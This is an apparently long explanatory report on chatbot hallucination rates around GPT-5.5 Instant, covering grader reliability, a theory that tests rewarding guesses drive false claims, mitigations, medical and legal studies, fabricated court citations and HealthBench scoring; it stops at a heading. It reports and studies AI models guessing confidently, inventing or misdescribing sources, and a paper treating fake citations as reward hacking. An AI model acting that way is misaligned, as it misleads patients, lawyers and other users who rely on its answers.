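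In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, two graduate students and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, labelled the same claims. The model agreed with each student slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. This suggests some disagreement is unavoidable, because people also differ over whether a claim is accurate. But the students' low agreement makes their labels a weak standard, so the result doesn't establish that the model was right.

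Fan and colleagues used a more careful standard. Two postgraduates extracted and checked claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers. An OpenAI model with web search matched their agreed verdict on 98.0% of claims when judging whether a cited work was real and correctly described. When judging whether the work supported the claim, the model matched their verdict on 84.9%, while the two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%.

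One of their examples shows why the second task is harder. A model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. A grader that checked only the paper's title and authors would have accepted the claim.

Search results can mislead a grader in a similar way. Some automatic checkers read only the short extracts that a search engine returns. They may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. When Fan and colleagues gave their grader the full text of web pages and papers, it agreed with people on 87.9% of judgements about whether the evidence supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for an older method that used only extracts. OpenAI's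 grader had web access, but OpenAI does not say how much of each page it read.

Splitting answers into claims seems to cause less trouble. Fan and colleagues' automatic extractor listed 128 claims from the ten answers, and only one didn't belong. It found every claim that the two people had found, and it found several that one or both had overlooked.

Graders agree with each other much more often when answers are short. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 responses to short factual questions. That agreement is weak evidence that grading was accurate on OpenAI's high-stakes set, because the two models could share a mistake and short answers are easier to check than a long answer about a contract or a course of treatment.

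None of these checks shows how well a grader agrees with practising doctors, lawyers or financial advisers on questions from their own fields. The students checked biographies and research papers, and OpenAI does not describe the qualifications of the people in its own check. Legal and medical claims often depend on the jurisdiction, the date or the patient, so a grader could find an accurate web page and still reach the wrong verdict.

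### How grading mistakes affect the comparison

A comparison between two models can still be valid if the grader is imperfect. It depends on which mistakes the grader makes and whether it makes them equally often for both models. The next table again uses invented numbers, and in every row the actual claim error rate falls from 8% to 3.8%.

| Grader | Measured rate, old model | Measured rate, new model | Measured fall |
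|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 8.0% | 3.8% | 52.5% |
| Misses 20% of false claims from both models | 6.4% | 3.0% | 52.5% |
| Also marks 2% of true claims as false | 8.2% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Misses 20% of the old model's false claims and 40% of the new model's, with no false alarms | 6.4% | 2.3% | 64% |

If a grader misses the same share of false claims from both models, both measured hallucination rates are too low, but the percentage fall is correct. Because most claims are true, a grader that also marks even a small share of true claims as false adds a similar amount to both models' totals. This makes the percentage fall look smaller, so OpenAI could have understated GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement if its grader had these faults.

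The last row is more troubling for the 52.5% figure, because if the newer model's remaining mistakes are subtler, the grader will miss more of them and the measured improvement will be too large. Better models may well make subtler mistakes, such as attributing a slightly wrong finding to a real paper. A grader trained on much of the same text as the model it checks may also share some of its errors, though web access should correct many of these.

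OpenAI could ask specialists to check a sample of answers from GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant without telling them which model wrote each one, then compare how many false claims the grader had missed from each model. The system card contains no such check.

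## Why chatbots make false claims and what can reduce them

OpenAI reported how much false claims fell with GPT-5.5 Instant, but not why. An earlier paper by its researchers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), offers a theory that traces false claims to two stages of a model's development. First, learning to predict text leaves a model prone to errors about facts that the text rarely states. Later, developers tune the model and compare versions using tests that reward a guess over "I don't know".

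### Errors from learning to predict text

Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Models repeat some mistakes from their training text, but the theory predicts that they would make false claims even if every sentence in that text were true. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays have no such pattern, so even a million of them don't help it predict another person's. The model learns only that a sentence about someone's birthday includes a date, so it produces a plausible one.

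The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Suppose someone mixes true statements and random false ones in equal numbers. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods:

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − corrections

One correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of false ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The other measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain, and training on text pushes a model toward similar calibration.

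For facts without a pattern, a simpler estimate is that the model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors come from facts missing from the training data, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such facts would come up. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appeared only once, about a fifth of the next facts drawn would probably be new.

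The estimate works best with a lot of data. With a billion training examples, the theorem's allowances for chance and for the number of possible dates reduce the 20% by about one percentage point. With a million examples, they reduce it by about 12 points.

Models seldom get capital cities wrong, as the theory predicts, because the training text repeats them so often. The theory fits references to books and articles less well. These also appear in many places, such as publishers' pages and CVs, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

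Under the theory, a finished chatbot can still avoid false claims. For example, a program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make one, though it would predict text poorly.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was GPQA, the science test OpenAI later used to promote GPT-5.5 Instant.

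They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where *t* is the confidence the tester wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is only 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

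The rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two small models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last column shows each model's score, calculated from the summary's figures with the penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
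| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, it scores much lower, although a program that always abstained would outscore both. Neither model was told of any penalty when it answered.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores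 of all four models at every penalty tested.

Without the consistency check, all four models in the experiment still guessed so much that they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions explained the rule.

### Objections and later findings

Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and false claims. The argument about grading is harder to test because a model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact, because its training rewarded guessing, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Its own experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve little for either kind of question, but the honest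 reply differs between the two.

A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues fits the guessing explanation. They asked models the same questions about little-known artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more false claims about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains some trace of an obscure paper, enough to give a guess some chance of being right, but no trace of an invented one.

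Another objection is to the definition of a fact in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this theory defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by letting the analyst decide which statements count as errors.

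The scoring rule also has a practical limit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. Researchers have responded in different ways. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs into the prompt of a model already in use, without changing any tests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores search-backed products with a penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It does not tell the products about the penalty, so it measures how willing they are to abstain in conditions closer to ordinary use.

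### What OpenAI mentions for GPT-5.5 Instant

Developers have at least six ways to lower the rate of false claims. OpenAI mentions some of them in its announcement and system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, but does not say how much any of them contributed to the 52.5% fall.

| Method | What OpenAI says about GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| A stronger underlying model | Calls it "a generally smarter model" |
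| Web search | Says it is better at deciding when to search |
| Reasoning before answering | Says it runs at low reasoning effort, without linking this to accuracy |
| Training against false claims | Does not mention it in describing the training or the hallucination tests |
| Abstaining more | Does not mention it in the announcement or the hallucination results |
| Saying less | Describes "tighter" answers, as an improvement in style |

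### Stronger models and web search

Stronger models usually make fewer false claims. On the citation-based test by Fan and colleagues, the rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, all without extended reasoning. The newer GPT-5.2 had a rate of 58.8%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models showed the same pattern, from 79.5% for the smallest to 60.0% for the largest. However, larger models cost more to run.

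A model can answer more questions correctly and still give wrong answers too often when it should decline to answer. The slower GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, which was a record at the time, according to the website Live in the Future. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten instead of declining to answer. These results are for GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5 Instant.

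Small models can be good at abstaining. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5% of the invented names, slightly more than the full GPT-5, although it had the highest rate of false claims of any model in Fan and colleagues' test. Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, rejected only 8%. Size alone does not determine whether a model abstains, so training probably plays a large part.

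Web search can supply facts that a model lacks. In Fan and colleagues' test, search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. The benefit varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search added | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
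| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Search reduced invented sources more than it reduced misreporting of real ones. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references on research questions fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share of its claims that its cited sources did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files, the main format for many papers. A user who clicks a link and finds a real paper may trust a claim that the paper does not support. Search also takes time, and it does not remove the incentive to guess when the results contain no clear answer.

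### Reasoning before answering

Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on legal questions at four levels of reasoning effort. False claims fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium, and fell to 25.7% at high. Low effort therefore gave about 85% of the total improvement, which is encouraging for GPT-5.5 Instant because it runs at low effort. But this does not explain the improvement over GPT-5.3 Instant, because Instant models could already reason briefly and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5 Instant reasons more.

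Other models gained less. Raising the reasoning effort for Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high lowered its rate only from 46.2% to 44.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse across all subjects than its ordinary one, at 76.8% against 75.8%. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often. Reasoning also makes the user wait longer and often produces a longer answer with more claims to check.

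### Training, abstaining and saying less

Developers can train a model to make fewer false claims, for example by having people or other models rate its answers and rewarding the better ones. Kalai and colleagues credit such methods with making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts first lowered its rate of false claims and later raised it. Fan and colleagues cite a warning that reinforcement training, which rewards a model for successful answers, can make it less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

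Some training methods teach a model when to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) has a model answer the same question several times, then groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward only if it labels answers in large groups "sure" and those in small groups "unsure". The paper reports a significant improvement in reliability, but consistent answers can still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. This is also why GPT-5 still got 14% of SimpleQA questions wrong after the consistency check.

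A model that abstains more often also gives fewer right answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. That trade-off is good for someone checking a drug dose, but perhaps poor for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

Leaving out detail also makes an answer more likely to be correct but less useful. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, "30 September" has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, while "sometime in autumn" has about a 1 in 4 chance.

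The evidence that saying less reduces false claims is mostly indirect. Fan and colleagues found that models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, and concluded that this created more chances for error. But GPT-5.2 had a much lower rate of false claims at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, even though it cited more sources on the legal questions (920 different sources, up from 647). Length is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when other things change too, and the researchers did not test shorter answers separately.

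The researchers found that errors can build up over a conversation. In the subjects that required citations, false claims became more common in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later, so one invented source can lead to several false claims.

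## Tests by outsiders of ChatGPT's accuracy in medicine, law and finance

The closest outside test of GPT-5.5 Instant in these three fields is a July 2026 medical study, but it could not confirm which GPT-5.5 model answered its questions. The evidence for law and finance comes from other models, specialised research tools and court records.

### Medicine: 150 questions about the lungs and breathing

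*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 on 150 questions, using the companies' ordinary websites. A hundred came from public enquiries by patients, and a panel of clinicians wrote the other fifty. The questions ranged from asthma and lung-cancer screening to emergencies. The researchers asked each question twice, in separate conversations, with memory turned off where possible.

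The researchers call the model "ChatGPT-5.5", but they could check only the name displayed on the website. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default at the time, so it probably wrote most of the answers unless the researchers selected Thinking. ChatGPT may also have passed some harder questions to GPT-5.5 Thinking. If Instant answered, it was probably not the version launched in May, because LLMBase's *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)* dates a newer version to 25 June.

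Before the test, the panel wrote down what a good answer to each question needed, including the warning signs and how soon the patient should get care. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. The first two agreed closely on which answers were acceptable, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

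In the first round, the physicians judged 88.0% of ChatGPT's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini and 74.0% for Grok. The table shows ChatGPT's failures, and one answer can appear in several rows.

| Problem in ChatGPT's answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not clinically acceptable | 18 of 150 | 12.0% |
| Major factual error | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |
| Major safety error | 5 of 150 | 3.3% |
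| Recommended care that was not urgent enough | 7 of 150 | 4.7% |
| Recommended care that was not urgent enough, emergencies only | 4 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Missed at least one essential warning sign, emergencies only | 6 of 50 | 12.0% |

Fourteen of the 18 unacceptable answers contained no major factual error but failed for other reasons, such as leaving out something important or recommending care too late. A test that only checks for false claims can miss such failures. For example, a reply to someone with sudden breathlessness and chest pain might describe a strained muscle accurately but never mention a blood clot in the lung, and the patient might stay at home as a result.

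The three chatbots' major factual errors were mostly overconfident diagnoses, incomplete readings of dangerous symptoms and wrong advice about medicines. Their safety errors included false reassurance and unsupported advice about changing prescription drugs or oxygen.

ChatGPT gave acceptable answers to 96% of low-risk questions, but only 90% of moderate-risk questions and 78% of emergency questions. Emergencies made up a third of the test, presumably far more than in ordinary use, so the overall failure rate of 12% is probably too high for everyday questions. If 90% of questions were low-risk, 8% moderate-risk and 2% emergencies, the same results would give a failure rate of about 5%.

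The counts of serious errors are also small. Four answers in 150 had major factual errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 7% for the error rate. For the share of emergencies in which ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough, the interval is about 3% to 19%.

When the researchers asked the same 150 questions again about ten days later, ChatGPT gave clinically equivalent advice for 141. Eight of the other nine pairs of answers differed in ways that could change what a patient did, and one pair was contradictory. Asking twice is a poor safety check because the model usually repeats its advice whether or not it is right.

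Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (March 2026) describes an earlier test, a first independent safety analysis of OpenAI's health product. The analysis found that ChatGPT Health did not always respond reliably to emergencies or to people with suicidal thoughts.

Some press reports from 2026 give higher error rates, but for chatbots as a group rather than for ChatGPT alone. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT and four rivals were "highly problematic". Yesil (2026), in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, reported that consumer chatbots failed on nearly 24% of basic health questions.

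### Law: answers based on retrieved sources

Legal research tools often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant legal texts and a language model answers from them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares legal RAG systems built on different models. As an additional check, the researchers used 142 questions from an outside legal expert, half on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and half on civil law. The researchers found that systems built on OpenAI's models had the lowest rates of false claims and those built on Meta's small Llama3-8B had the highest.

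GPT-4 and GPT-5 differed more in the kind of errors they made than in the total. GPT-4 often had a slightly lower overall error rate, but GPT-5 was consistently less likely to contradict the legal texts it was given. This is an improvement because a claim that contradicts the law is usually worse than one that merely lacks support.

The paper concludes that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. One remaining difficulty is questions that rest on a false premise. If someone asks which article of the GDPR bans all cookies, a model may pick an article and explain it instead of saying that none does.

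Published error rates in law are high. In the test by Fan and colleagues, about a third of GPT-5.2's claims about legal cases were false, and web search did not reduce the rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Newer tools may do better, but even these products designed for legal research made errors, so a link to a court ruling doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answer is reliable.

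GPT-5 is better at finding false citations when it has the tools and time to check them. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers had AI agents search court opinions to check citations for wrong page references, false quotations and misdescribed rulings. GPT-5 found a larger share of every type of error than the other models. It caught more than 80% of the false quotations and misdescribed rulings, while weaker models caught about half. Anthropic's Claude Code raised fewer false alarms.

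GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per check and often searched within an opinion it had already retrieved. An Instant model answering in a few seconds is unlikely to do as much. Even GPT-5 missed some false legal citations in a task designed for finding them. This matters for OpenAI's accuracy test, which relies on a model to find errors in legal answers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers, so some claims were hard for any of them to check.

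### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up.

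The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 by early May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin includes a case if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. With some exceptions, he leaves out cases in which one side merely accuses the other. A British count by the barrister Matthew Lee also includes suspected cases, and it reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

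Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's list in early May 2026, 42 involved invented material, usually court cases, and most of the others involved false quotations or misdescribed rulings. People representing themselves were responsible in 28 of the 50, and lawyers in 18. In one of the others, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. A lawyer in Alabama received a $17,200 penalty for five invented cases and three false quotations.

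Only four of those 50 entries name the AI tool used. Three name products sold for legal research, and the other lists "Claude or ChatGPT". For most of the rest, Charlotin records the use of AI as "Implied", so nobody can attribute the error to a particular company, let alone to one version of ChatGPT. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so even the newest of these decisions, dated 6 May, concerned a document written before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant.

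New cases appear to be declining. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible. This is plausible, especially because lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

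However, delays in finding cases may explain part of the decline. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations courts missed. The count would fall if lawyers checked their citations more carefully, even with no improvement in the models.

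### Finance: errors in summaries

The evidence on finance is much weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) is about methods for detecting false claims, including in summaries of financial texts, and does not measure ChatGPT's accuracy. But it lists ten types of error that a model can make even when it has the right document.

Suppose a report states that a bank's profit rose 4% in the second quarter, excluding a one-off legal charge. A summary could get the percentage, bank or quarter wrong, invent a cause such as staff cuts, or omit that the figure excludes the legal charge. A reader can check the percentage quickly but may never notice the omission, which could matter more to an investor.

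The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge each summary twice and counted an error if either judgement found one. This catches more errors than a single judgement would, but it also produces more false alarms. If each judgement wrongly flagged 5% of accurate summaries, independently of the other, the two together would flag almost 10%.

Summaries also don't test whether a model's information about the rules is up to date. The IRS published its main income thresholds for 2026 in October 2025, after GPT-5.5 Instant's knowledge cutoff. Unless the model searched for them, it could give the 2025 figures with no sign that they were out of date.

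### General knowledge: wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, includes questions on health, law and business, as well as science, the humanities and software. It separates wrong answers from abstentions by using this measure:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

GPT-5.5 at xhigh reasoning effort answered 57% of questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions, or about 37% of the total. It declined to answer, or was only partly right, on the other 6%.

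Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. If GPT-5.5 had matched that rate with its own knowledge unchanged, it would have answered only about 15% of the questions wrongly. That reduction in wrong answers could matter more to someone asking about a drug or a tax rule than a few extra points of accuracy.

These figures are for the slower GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 20.3% when Artificial Analysis tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. That score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

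The AA-Omniscience results from April are also not comparable with the current ones, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% even on this harder version, so language models do not inevitably have rates as high as GPT-5.5's.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tests more recent facts, with questions about emerging news over 14 days. GPT-5 got about one question in seven wrong, compared with one in 22 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers warn that people may rely more on a system that is wrong 5% of the time than on one that is wrong 30% of the time. Axios raised a similar concern about GPT-5.5 Instant.

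### How these results compare with OpenAI's

The error rates in the table below range from 2.7% to about 37%, partly because the tests count different things.

| Test | Model | Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | "ChatGPT-5.5" | Lungs and breathing | 2.7% of answers had a major factual error |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | GPT-5 | Emerging news | About 14% of questions |
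| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | Legal cases | 33.5% of claims |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | Difficult facts in six fields | About 37% of questions |

Even within medicine, measured error rates vary greatly with the questions and grading rules. Fan and colleagues used specialised questions about medical guidelines and also required each claim to be supported by its cited source. GPT-5.2's error rate on their test was 74.0% without search and 48.8% with it. In the respiratory study, physicians mostly graded answers to patients' questions, and the 2.7% figure includes only major factual errors.

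In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, GPT-5 correctly answered 91 of 100 exam questions on physical therapy, 83 on speech-language pathology and 79 on occupational therapy. These questions test professional knowledge, but answering a patient may also require noticing a danger the patient has not asked about.

The 2.7% from the respiratory study can't replace the error rates missing from OpenAI's published text. OpenAI counted false claims in answers to deliberately difficult prompts, while the physicians judged answers by standards written for each question. The physicians could catch dangerous omissions that OpenAI's count would miss, but they could also pass answers with small errors that OpenAI would count.

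Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.3 Instant, so their study can't confirm or refute the 52.5% fall. The study was also too small to measure a fall of that size reliably. If the older model had made major factual errors in 5.4% of its answers, twice the rate the study found, researchers would need roughly 800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Artificial Analysis found that the slower model, GPT-5.5, scored 14 points higher on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.4 did at the same xhigh effort. It attributes most of that gain to greater knowledge and describes the improvement in the hallucination rate as modest.

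## Medical answers: HealthBench and the health announcement of June 2026

OpenAI tests its models' medical answers mainly with HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded for omissions and bad advice as well as false statements. At launch, GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher on it than GPT-5.3 Instant. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI claimed that the model was now comparable to its Thinking models on health, which is hard to reconcile with the scores it had already published.

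### How HealthBench grades an answer

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of AI models' medical answers. OpenAI executives argued that many existing medical tests "do not reflect realistic scenarios", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, The Decoder reported.

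The physicians wrote the grading criteria. OpenAI created the conversations, rather than taking them from real consultations, through "synthetic generation and human adversarial testing", according to HLTH (2025). This means that language models wrote some of them, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others. The themes include emergency referrals, uncertainty and asking for missing context.

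Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria, and TechRound puts the total at 48,562. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and physicians set the points according to how important they thought it was. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then marks which criteria apply to the answer. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

In an invented example, a user writes that their father's speech has suddenly become slurred and asks whether he should sleep it off.

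| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises noting when the symptoms began | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin while waiting | −6 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Answer B loses half the points because it never mentions an ambulance, even though every statement in it could be true. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists factual accuracy, suitable escalation and following the user's instructions among the things a criterion can cover.

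Answer A shows how a respectable HealthBench average can include some dangerous answers. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding, yet the answer scores 70% because its good points outweigh the bad advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this scoring "compensatory" and contrasts it with its own test of Chinese medical cases, which requires answers to reach a threshold.

The points also depend on the judgement of the physicians who set them. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why it ranks one criterion above another or formally link its criteria to medical guidelines. The paper promotes a competing test, but the objection is fair, because a reader can't tell whether an answer lost points for departing from accepted practice or from one physician's preference. But HealthBench is public, so outsiders can inspect the criteria and run the test themselves, using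 the UK AI Security Institute's ready-made version, *HealthBench*, if they wish.

### Hard, Consensus and Professional

HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that the leading models of 2025 handled badly. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and includes a criterion only if most of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it suited the conversation. These criteria cover basics that a good model should almost always get right, and recent OpenAI models all score around 95 out of 100.

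HealthBench Professional is a newer, separate test of clinicians' work. It contains 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and physicians wrote a checklist for each. The cases cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third came from doctors deliberately looking for models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, so a score of 40 does not mean a model gets 60% of ordinary medical questions wrong.

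OpenAI now gives HealthBench Professional more weight than the original HealthBench. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other tests the company had held back much better than gains on the original did. OpenAI believed the original was nearing a "noise ceiling" for the best models, the point at which inconsistent criteria and grading hide any further progress.

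### GPT-5.5 Instant's scores at launch

The table shows the scores OpenAI published in May for four Instant models, on a scale of 0 to 100 and adjusted for length.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
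| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 5.5 points on HealthBench Professional, its largest gain. Most of that gain made up for declines over the winter, as scores on the test had fallen with each of the two previous releases. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, which came out in November 2025. On HealthBench Hard, it scored slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant.

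OpenAI's table has no margins of error. Assuming that scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 3.6 points for HealthBench Professional and 1.2 for the full HealthBench. The gains of 5.5 and 1.8 points over GPT-5.3 Instant would then be unlikely to result from chance alone, but the 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.1 Instant could.

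### Why OpenAI adjusts for length

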